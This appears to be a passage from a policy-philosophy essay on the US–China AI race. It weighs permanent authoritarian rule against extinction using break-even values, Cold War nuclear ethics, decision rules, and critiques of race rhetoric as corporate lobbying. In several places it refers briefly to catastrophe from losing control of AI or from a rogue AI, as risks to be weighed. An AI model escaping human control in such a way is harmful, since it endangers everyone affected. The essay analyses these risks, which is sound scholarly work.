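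There are serious reasons to believe that a rival's lead could become permanent rule. Aschenbrenner argues that obedient robot soldiers would remove the mutinies and coups that bring down many regimes. Alexander argues that nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity. War and competition with richer neighbors have brought down other regimes, but a state that dominated the whole world would have no such neighbors. AI could also run the economy well enough to avoid the shortages that discredited Soviet communism. A ruler's death often starts a struggle for power, but it would matter less if AI kept enforcing the ruler's instructions.

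None of this stops the rulers from changing their minds. The Soviet Union fell apart after its own leaders began reforms, and an obedient AI would have carried out the reforms as faithfully as the repression. The regime could prevent such reforms by giving its AI instructions that nobody could alter, but then the rulers would have to hand their power to the AI, which few dictators would want to do. If they kept the power to change its instructions, rivals within the regime could fight over that power.

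The regime would also have to keep control of its AI year after year. Even if the risk of losing control were only 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of losing it at some point in 500 years would be about 63 per cent. The dictatorship would then end in catastrophe, which would not help the people it governed.

Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and that uncertainty makes permanence more likely than the 1 per cent figure suggests. If there is a one-in-ten chance that AI cuts the yearly risk of collapse to 0.01 per cent, and a nine-in-ten chance that it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 500 years is about 10 per cent, almost all of it from the first possibility. The 50 per cent in the worked example is justified only if AI is about as likely as not to remove nearly every cause of collapse at once. Using 10 per cent instead lowers the probability of permanent rule after a Chinese lead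 to 2 per cent, and the break-even value to about −5.

### Whether racing provokes war or helps China catch up

So far the worked example has assumed that racing makes a Chinese lead much less likely and that China won't react to being left behind, but it might. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the United States gained a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a contest with only one winner makes conflict more likely, including over Taiwan.

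If the positions were reversed, and Chinese companies were six months ahead, refused to discuss safety and talked about permanent dominance, many people in Washington would call for sabotage or worse. A war over Taiwan would also endanger the advantage in computing power that Parrack's argument relies on, because Taiwanese factories make the most advanced American chips.

Slowing down would give both governments more time to exchange information and check alarming reports, but it wouldn't remove this danger. China may fear the size of America's expected advantage more than how quickly American companies gain it, and chip controls can seem threatening even during a slowdown.

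Racing may also speed up China's own progress, because Chinese developers take so much from new American models, as the AI Futures Project points out. Suppose this halves the benefit of racing, so that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points instead of 40. At the original one-in-ten chance of permanent rule, racing then reduces the risk of a Chinese victory by only 2 points, and the break-even value falls from −0.25 to −1.5. If racing also adds 2 points of war risk, with a war worth 0.4 as before, the total loss is 6.2 points and the break-even value is −2.1. An advocate could restore a positive value by showing that American security is good enough to keep China from copying each advance, and that Beijing would accept a growing American lead without a fight.

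## Whether permanent authoritarian rule is worse than extinction

Even if a Chinese victory led to permanent rule, v would be negative only if a world under that rule were worse than a world with no people. Philosophers debated a very similar comparison in the 1950s, between Soviet tyranny and nuclear war. They were more explicit than AI strategists have been, but few of their arguments lead to a negative v.

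### Jaspers, Hook and Russell on the atom bomb

In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers compared the atom bomb with totalitarian rule: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living" (quoted in *Books*, Time's 1961 review). Jaspers himself had been due to be sent to a concentration camp in 1945, but American troops reached Heidelberg first. Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight. Jaspers regarded existence without freedom as mere biological survival, and he thought people could rightly stake "individual life as well as all life" on a life worth living. He therefore refused to accept totalitarian domination as a way to escape nuclear war.

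Here v is the value of life under permanent tyranny, on a scale where extinction is 0 and survival in freedom is 1. If tyranny and extinction both destroy everything worth having, they are equally bad and v is 0. Refusing to surrender can be justified even if v is above 0. If standing firm carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 0.7, so it is better than certain tyranny for anyone who puts v below 0.7. Jaspers's position requires a lower v, because he thought humanity would probably destroy itself unless people changed inwardly. At a 90 per cent risk, v would have to be below 0.1.

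In 1958 the American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, argued about the same choice with Bertrand Russell, who was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. According to Time's summary, repeated in a hostile Christianity Today article (1958), Russell thought disarmament would probably bring Communist domination but that this was "preferable to the prospect of nuclear war". Hook replied in "Foreign Policy for Survival", published in *The New Leader* on 7 April. Russell answered in May, and another article by Hook followed.

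Russell expected a Communist empire to change or fall eventually, as other tyrannies had, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. That is a good reason to put v well above 0 for a tyranny that ends, but not for a permanent one. Someone could therefore agree with Russell about the Soviet Union and still think permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

In October 1945, Russell had seemed to take the other side. Lackey, in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, quotes him preferring an atomic war to "universal domination" by a government as evil as the Nazis. But the few bombs of 1945 could not have killed everyone, and the hydrogen bomb was about a thousand times more powerful. Russell's preferences could have been the same in 1945 and later. If he valued extinction at 0, tyranny at 0.3 and a terrible war that most people survived at 0.5, he would have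 preferred such a war to tyranny, and tyranny to extinction.

Hook mostly disputed the choice itself. In a later essay, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror was preventing both. He warned that a West that disarmed might end up "both Red and Dead", and he doubted that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Besides these claims about probability, he made the moral argument that people who died fighting Hitler could fairly ask why anyone had expected them to give their lives if the survivors were going to submit to another brutal despotism just to stay alive.

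That argument shows that freedom can be worth dying for, but the soldiers who fought Hitler expected other people to live on in freedom. Bousquet explains that Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who greatly admired Jaspers's book, thought nuclear war would make such sacrifices meaningless because it would leave no later generations to benefit from them. Hannah Arendt argued in 1962 that risking one's own life for freedom is very different from risking the existence of the human species. A prisoner's preference for death over slavery is therefore little evidence about v.

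McMahan (1986) considers the probabilities that slogans like "better red than dead" leave out. Someone who believed the slogan might support a policy that made nuclear war less likely even if it made Soviet domination more likely, within limits. The break-even value expresses the same trade-off: at a v of 0.5, cutting the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points offsets an increase of up to 4 points in the risk of domination.

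### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated in a blog post for Econlib (2008). This estimate is compatible with any view of how bad such a government would be. He also warns people who want a world government to deal with other dangers that they may be inviting the "greater threat". Like Bessent's "biggest risk", that phrase could refer to likelihood, harm or both.

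A thousand years of tyranny is also very different from permanent tyranny. Suppose humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years. If it instead spent a thousand of those years in worthless existence under tyranny and then recovered fully, it would lose only 0.1 per cent of its future. For someone who counts every generation equally, v would be 0.999. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would set v far lower, because none of them would see the recovery.

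The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risks to include both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. His 2002 list of these risks included a repressive totalitarian world regime. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* classifies lasting worldwide totalitarianism as what Ord calls an "enforced" dystopia, one that a few people impose on everyone else.

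A permanent dictatorship and extinction can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. If extinction has a v of 0, a dictatorship could have a v of 0.1, 0 or −5, making it slightly better than extinction, equally bad or worse, and it would be an existential catastrophe in each case. Some researchers object that defining existential risk by lost value builds one group's idea of a good future into the definition.

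80,000 Hours suggests that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar claim, arguing that such a regime would trap huge numbers of people with almost no hope of escape. But extinction leaves no hope either, so the loss of hope can make tyranny nearly as bad as extinction but not worse. Tyranny can be worse only because of what happens to people under the regime.

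### Assumptions that decide the sign of v

In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive now, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who might ever be born. The answer hugely affects how much is at stake, but it need not affect v, because v is a ratio. If lives under the regime are half as good as free ones, and there are just as many of them, v is 0.5 on any of the three counts.

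Counting future people lowers v, the value of the regime's future as a fraction of a free one's, if the regime would keep the population small. A free civilization that spread through space might have a thousand times as many people as a regime that stayed on Earth. If lives under the regime were also half as good, v would be 0.0005. That is practically 0, the value of extinction, but it still doesn't make the regime worse than extinction.

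Some people think that creating miserable lives does harm but creating happy ones does no good. On this view, extinction is bad only for people who already exist, while a permanent tyranny keeps adding victims. Suppose the rest of each living person's life is worth 1 in freedom and 0.5 under the regime, and 1 per cent of every later generation of 8 billion have a life worth −1. The present generation contributes 4 billion to the regime's total and each later one subtracts 80 million, so after 50 generations the total falls to 0, the value of extinction, and it keeps falling. But the same reasoning makes extinction better than a long, free future in which a few people in each generation are miserable, which hardly anyone who warns about Chinese dominance would accept.

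The comparison with extinction depends partly on whether lives under the regime are worth living. People under past dictatorships still had families, friends and ordinary pleasures. If most lives under a permanent regime are worth 0.5, and the population is the same as in a free world, the result depends on how many people the regime makes miserable and how miserable they are. The figures below are invented.

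| Share of people in misery | Value of each such life | v |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | 0.25 |
| 20% | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −100 | About 0 |
| 1% | −100 | About −0.5 |

Ordinary misery has to be widespread to make v negative, but extreme suffering can do it while affecting very few people. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, whose argument BioEdge (2025) discusses, thinks people may overestimate how bad extinction would be because they don't recognize how awful extreme agony is. If he is right, whether a regime censors its critics matters less than whether it tortures them, for how long, and whether AI would let it torture more people. The same standard applies to a free world, which would also contain some agony.

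The value v of a permanent authoritarian regime depends partly on whether welfare can make up for lost freedom. If freedom accounts for 40 per cent of the value of success and welfare for the rest, a regime that provides 80 per cent of the welfare and no freedom has a v of 0.48. Someone who thinks, as Jaspers did, that welfare is worthless without freedom should put v at 0. To put v below 0, she has to believe that being dominated is in itself bad enough to outweigh everything good in a comfortable life.

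The belief that no amount of welfare can compensate for domination is coherent, and slavery is the natural example. But it implies that almost any risk of extinction would be justified to avoid even a tiny chance of permanent tyranny. It also seems to imply that a country under such rule would be better empty, which few people would say of North Korea. A defender can answer that North Koreans may one day be free.

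The ranking depends partly on whether the regime could still be reformed. A 10 per cent chance of recovery, early enough to save nearly all of humanity's future, adds 0.1 to v. This makes v positive unless life under the regime, if it never ended, would be worth less than about −0.11. With a 1 per cent chance, v is negative if that value is below about −0.01. So someone who calls a regime permanent but privately thinks it has a fair chance of falling should be reluctant to rank it below extinction.

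Jaspers doubted that tyranny would last forever, and according to Time's reviewer, he thought people might regain their freedom in some tortuous way. He was less hopeful about a world where despotism had captured even the last free powers. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* that appears in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he wrote that "there would no longer be an outside" and that the hope of liberation would be very distant. Caplan raised a similar worry in draft passages he posted on Econlib (2005). He argued that totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to demoralizing outside influences to keep up with freer rivals, but a world government would have no rivals to keep up with.

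A regime that nobody can remove may still become milder. If it is equally likely to settle at 0.6 or at −0.4, v is 0.1. A permanent regime might also prevent something worse. Huemer (2020), in an essay on the case for tyranny, argues that technology may eventually let a single person destroy everything cheaply and easily. If a free civilization had an even chance of destroying itself early on, and a surveillance state with lives half as good had no chance of doing so, the two would be worth the same and v would be 1. However, a free society might find gentler protections, and a regime that relies on AI has its own dangers.

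### Two forum essays on a future led by China

The forum contributor who simulated a race with China assumed that a Chinese-led future would be worth 0.80 or 0.85. Two more recent forum essays give arguments about what such a future would be like, and both rate it well above extinction.

One writer who supports the United States takes a mostly utilitarian view. The writer calls China's persecution of minorities deeply tragic, but expects it to matter little in a future with trillions of people. The writer suggests that repression might ease if everyone knew that overthrowing the government was impossible, because leaders would have less to fear from protest. Tiny drones could stop violent rebels without anyone having to police ordinary speech. Superintelligence might also make central planning work well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the 1958–1962 campaign that caused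 a famine. The writer tentatively expects the average person's welfare to be fairly high.

The part on repression is open to serious doubts, some of which the writer raises. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when secure, and free speech that can't change anything may not be worth much. Anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will also think worse of this future than a utilitarian does.

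The essay still concludes that an American lead would be better, because the best futures may need a lot of moral progress. The writer thinks liberal societies are better at taking new ideas seriously and more likely to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds. The writer takes Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is a liberal democracy, as evidence that the obstacle is China's system of government rather than its culture. If Chinese rule produced pleasant lives but missed nine tenths of what a free civilization could achieve, v would be 0.1, so a very low v can describe a world that most of its inhabitants would enjoy.

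The strongest comments question whether a Western-led future would be better. One reader, whose family had a painful history with the CCP, was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP. The reader doubted that Western government would keep its present form after advanced AI, and feared that Western subcultures might set up private territories with vast computing power and their own rules. The reader also pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West.

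Another commenter replied with survey results that come closer to supporting a negative v than anything in the essay. Among more than 1,000 people who passed checks for careless answers, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans consistently endorsed statements such as that they would create a system to make people who deserve it "feel unbearable pain forever". A ruler who acted on such views could make v negative by tormenting a tiny part of the population. But the respondents were members of the public, so their answers reveal little about what Chinese leaders would do. The gap between the countries is also fairly small, and if Americans might build the same system, an American victory would be worth much less than 1.

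The other essay asks whether people outside the two governments should care who wins, and its writer concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse". Much of the argument is about which country would slow down or stop a rogue AI. The writer suspects that the CCP's determination to keep power would make it quick to see such an AI as a threat, though local officials might hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. This part of the argument bears on the probability of catastrophe but not on v.

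Only the rest of the essay discusses what either country would do with obedient AI. The writer thinks the United States has also used AI irresponsibly, and that its present inequality makes it unlikely to share the wealth from superintelligence fairly. An American oligarchy might be preferable to a Chinese one, but the writer calls it only a "less bad hell". If the American future is worth 0.5 and the Chinese one 0.4, with extinction still at 0, then replacing the Chinese future with the American one gains 0.1, while replacing the American future with extinction loses 0.5. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point of catastrophe risk for every five points of Chinese victory risk it prevents.

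A commenter was surprised that the essay gave so little attention to how the CCP might use AI to enforce party loyalty and ideological conformity. The writer agreed and admitted to being vague about it. This is the essay's biggest weakness. A country can be wasteful, unequal and reckless abroad and still leave its citizens free to object, but automated control of people's beliefs could destroy much of the value of their lives even if they were comfortable.

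### What the strategists leave out

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Andreessen all describe surveillance and repression that would be good reasons to put v below 1. But most strategy texts don't discuss whether people in such a world would be better off never having existed. Aschenbrenner's willingness to leave the CCP in charge of China suggests that he wouldn't claim this.

The case for many of these policies doesn't depend on whether permanent authoritarian rule is worse than extinction. If chip controls and a larger lead add no danger, any v below 1 is enough to justify them. Where racing does add danger, a v between 0 and 1 can still justify a good deal of it. The table shows how much extra catastrophe risk a person should accept to cut the risk of authoritarian victory by 10 percentage points.

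| v | Most catastrophe risk worth adding |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 9 points |
| 0 | 10 points |
| −1 | 20 points |

Lowering v from 0.1 to 0 makes almost no difference, so a strategist who thinks Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction gains little by claiming that it would be just as bad. Only much more dangerous policies, such as full-speed development, need a strongly negative v to justify them. In the AI Futures Project's example of that policy, the break-even value was −2.5 if racing cut the risk of an authoritarian victory by 10 percentage points. Surveillance and censorship alone are unlikely to produce a value that low. For v to reach −2.5 when most lives under the regime were worth 0.5, about 3 per cent of the population would have to live in torment a hundred times as bad as a free life is good.

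## When "unacceptable" is a rule or a means of persuasion

Break-even values apply only to people who weigh outcomes by their probability. An official who calls a Chinese victory unacceptable may instead be following a rule that forbids certain risks, warning Beijing, reassuring allies, or trying to win an argument in Washington about chips and data centers. Inferring v from her policy could then misrepresent what she believes.

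### Rules for choosing between disasters

In the earlier example, the slower option carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of authoritarian victory. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent and lowers the chance of authoritarian victory to 10 per cent. The table applies four decision rules to that choice.

| Rule | Slower option | Racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
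| Highest expected value, with v at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Race |
| Maximin | Could end in either disaster | Could end in either disaster | No difference |
| Absolute priority for avoiding authoritarian victory | 30% chance of it | 10% chance of it | Race |
| Disaster avoidance | 40% chance of some disaster | 25% chance of some disaster | Race |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Racing and not racing could each end in catastrophe or authoritarian victory, so their worst outcomes are the same and maximin can't decide between them. It can decide only when an option completely rules out one of these disasters. Suppose a verified freeze ruled out catastrophe but left a 60 per cent chance of authoritarian victory, while racing brought a 99 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under maximin,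 anyone who thought catastrophe the worse outcome would have to choose the freeze, which few people would do. An advocate of racing can appeal to maximin only if racing completely rules out authoritarian victory and the advocate already accepts the strongest claim about defeat, that it would be worse than catastrophe.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding authoritarian victory means choosing the option that makes it least likely and considering everything else only to break ties. Suppose racing lowered the chance of authoritarian victory from 30 per cent to 29.9 and raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 70. A person with this priority would still race, whereas someone who weighted each outcome by its probability would race only if v were below −599. Under the same rule, a project sure to kill everyone would rank above any policy that left China the smallest chance of winning,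 because human extinction would make an authoritarian victory impossible.

Nothing suggests that the writers who take catastrophe seriously would give absolute priority to preventing Chinese rule. Aschenbrenner would delay for six months in the most dangerous period, even though this would help China somewhat. Anthropic has postponed a training run, which absolute priority would forbid if it helped China even slightly. Vance said he didn't know whether America could pause. Someone with an absolute priority would have known, because a pause that China ignored would raise the risk of Chinese rule. Andreessen and Trump are harder to test because they deny that racing could bring catastrophe, so they could hold the rule without expecting to sacrifice anything for it.

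A milder rule sets a ceiling on the risk of authoritarian victory and minimizes the risk of catastrophe within that limit. Amodei's refusal to slow down by more than the American lead has roughly this form, and so does Lifland's fallback of going as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the example, a ceiling of 20 per cent excludes the slower option, while a ceiling of 30 per cent allows it. Meeting the lower ceiling adds 5 points to the risk of catastrophe. If it added 50 points, most people would raise the ceiling, and they would then be weighing one danger against the other.

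For the nuclear version of this problem, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle, which recommends choosing the option with the lower chance of ending in any disaster. Deterrence carried a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving it up carried a greater risk of the lesser one, domination by the rival superpower. Kavka thought that neither expected value nor maximin suited this kind of choice under uncertainty. Using his principle, he concluded that even a utilitarian could permit deterrence.

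This is the most sympathetic way to understand someone who calls both outcomes unacceptable. Adding the two probabilities leads to the same choices as setting v at 0, but she doesn't have to believe that v is 0. She may be sure that extinction would be worse but doubt that anyone can say how much worse. But the principle is sensible only if the two disasters are similarly bad. If permanent Chinese rule were worth 0.8, treating it like extinction would be a serious mistake.

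The principle also doesn't help much with the most dangerous policies. In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development raises the chance of catastrophe from 40 per cent to 75, so it passes Kavka's test only if it lowers the risk of an authoritarian victory by more than 35 points. Even then, Kavka's defense of nuclear deterrence doesn't support running that risk, because it dealt with a case where the graver disaster was also the less likely one. Here the graver disaster is catastrophe, which at 75 per cent would be by far the more likely.

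### Threats and promises

Strategists in the 1950s had another reason to talk as if they would risk everything. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Frederick Kroon describes their view that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that seriously threatening one could be rational. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka considers a defender who believes that retaliation would be wrong but intends it anyway. The intention seems evil, yet it may prevent an attack without harming anyone.

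If "unacceptable" is a threat of this kind, we can infer almost nothing about v from it. An official who privately puts v at 0.8 has the same reason to make the threat as one who puts it at −2, as long as Beijing would believe it. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the slogan "Better dead than Red" to mean that losing seemed worse than *risking* nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI in the same way. But a person can risk a war in the hope of deterring it and still think the war would be worse than defeat.

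Whether such a threat would restrain China depends on its wording. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a table of payoffs to set out the view they oppose. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose Washington promises to match whatever China does. China then gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it should hold back. If Washington instead announces that it must win and will race whatever happens, China gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it should race.

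Most statements from American officials resemble persuasion more than a rule. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" includes no condition that Beijing could meet to avoid a race. Bessent was speaking at a Breitbart event when he said there would be "no day after tomorrow," and that is an odd place to send China a signal.

Nuclear threats also create less immediate risk than racing does. Apart from the danger of accidents, a threat to retaliate can deter a rival without causing any harm, because no missiles need to be launched. A country that races to prove its resolve adds to the risk of catastrophe from the first day, whether or not it convinces its rival.

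A government might use the same language to hold an alliance together. Allies that give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China lose money every year, and they will be reluctant to continue if they suspect Washington will change its mind. Calling defeat unacceptable is a way of promising that it won't. But Washington has weakened that promise. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They infer that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

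### Race talk as lobbying

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of both an AI race and talk of one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitious public goals.

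Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, writing that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the real race is between American companies, which invoke Chinese AGI to resist oversight. They point out that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

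This is good evidence about the Chinese government's aims at the time, but calling the competition "fiction" now goes too far. Chinese companies have come within months of American ones, and could overtake them, without any plan in Beijing to dominate the world. The criticism also concerns how likely an authoritarian victory is and leaves open how bad one would be.

There is plenty of evidence that companies use the race with China to argue for policies they want. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Andreessen's firm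 funded a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national-security framing in submissions by Anthropic and Google, and calls the resulting argument against regulation "nearly irresistible".

The companies disagree about what winning requires, and their answers tend to suit their businesses. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants to deny China chips. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. It is therefore hard to predict which policy someone will support just from knowing that they want America to win.

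Advocates may leave out an argument that could turn people against their proposal. McMahan noticed that defenders of nuclear deterrence rarely appealed to the fear of nuclear destruction, although many of them believed that deterrence prevented it. He suspected they knew that this fear leads people to oppose nuclear weapons. Advocates of an AI race could make a similar argument, since Aschenbrenner claims that a large American lead would reduce the risk of losing control. The congressional commission's recommendation doesn't use it. The commission wanted money for a crash program and had little to gain by reminding Congress that the program might end in disaster.

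Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions first, since his worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have power because the government can punish a bank, but a company can invite evaluators in without giving them that power. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company.

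Karpf is criticizing self-regulation, and his argument would stand even if Amodei were right about China. That criticism matters most for Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely, because Anthropic would decide when that point had come. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run counts a little in Amodei's favor, though Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous abilities by only a few days.

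### Why an interested speaker may still be right

A speaker's motive for making a claim makes the statement less informative, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. She hears this claim from an executive who would profit from a contest with China, and who would make it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. Her estimate should rise only to 31 per cent, so she has to look at the arguments. If the claim came from someone who stood to lose by it, and who would make it 40 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent if it were false, her estimate should rise to 77 per cent.

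The factual claims can be checked without knowing anyone's motives. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, but whether better sensors would make submarines vulnerable doesn't depend on his investments. Critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, yet its article describes that foundation's part in spreading the race story. That passage deserves more trust than usual because it goes against the funder's interests.

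Some officials also seem to have privately believed what others used as a slogan. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with President Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that those officials had calculated every move to keep it from winning. Officials can also try to influence reporters in private conversations, but they had less need to perform in them.

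A senator who votes for faster development because a lobbyist told her that defeat would be final accepts the added risk of catastrophe, even if the lobbyist said it only to persuade her. If she weighs outcomes by their probability, the vote is still justified only if her v is below the break-even value calculated from her own estimates.

### Questions that would tell the readings apart

Interviewers usually ask politicians whether they want America to win. Three other questions would reveal much more.

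| What "unacceptable" means | At what catastrophe risk would you stop? | Which agreement would you accept? | What evidence would change your mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgment that weighs both dangers | A figure, higher for someone with a lower v | One that improves the overall odds | New estimates of either danger |
| An absolute rule against a rival's victory | None | Only one that does not help the rival | Only evidence about the rival's chances |
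| A threat or a promise | A figure, probably kept private | A matching promise that inspectors can verify | A change in the rival's behavior |
| A way to sell a policy | No settled figure | One that keeps the policy | None, as long as the policy is useful |

The point at which someone would stop supporting racing determines v, whereas their support for racing only sets an upper limit on it. Suppose racing lowers the risk of authoritarian victory by 20 percentage points. Someone who would accept up to 10 points of added catastrophe risk in exchange puts v at 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who would accept up to 40 points puts it at 1 − 40/20, or −1.

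The useful question to ask Amodei about agreements is whether he would accept a verified freeze that left China level with the United States. Trump could answer a similar question about whether he would slow down if inspectors could prove that China had. If he still refused to slow down, fear of falling behind could not be his only reason.

Few people on either side volunteer what would change their minds, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close. They oppose racing but grant that it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, and they think a country can influence whether its opponent does. Clear evidence that China would race whatever America did should therefore shift their view. Andreessen, who demands a test from people who fear extinction, should be able to say which experiment or accident would persuade him that building AI at full speed could end in catastrophe.
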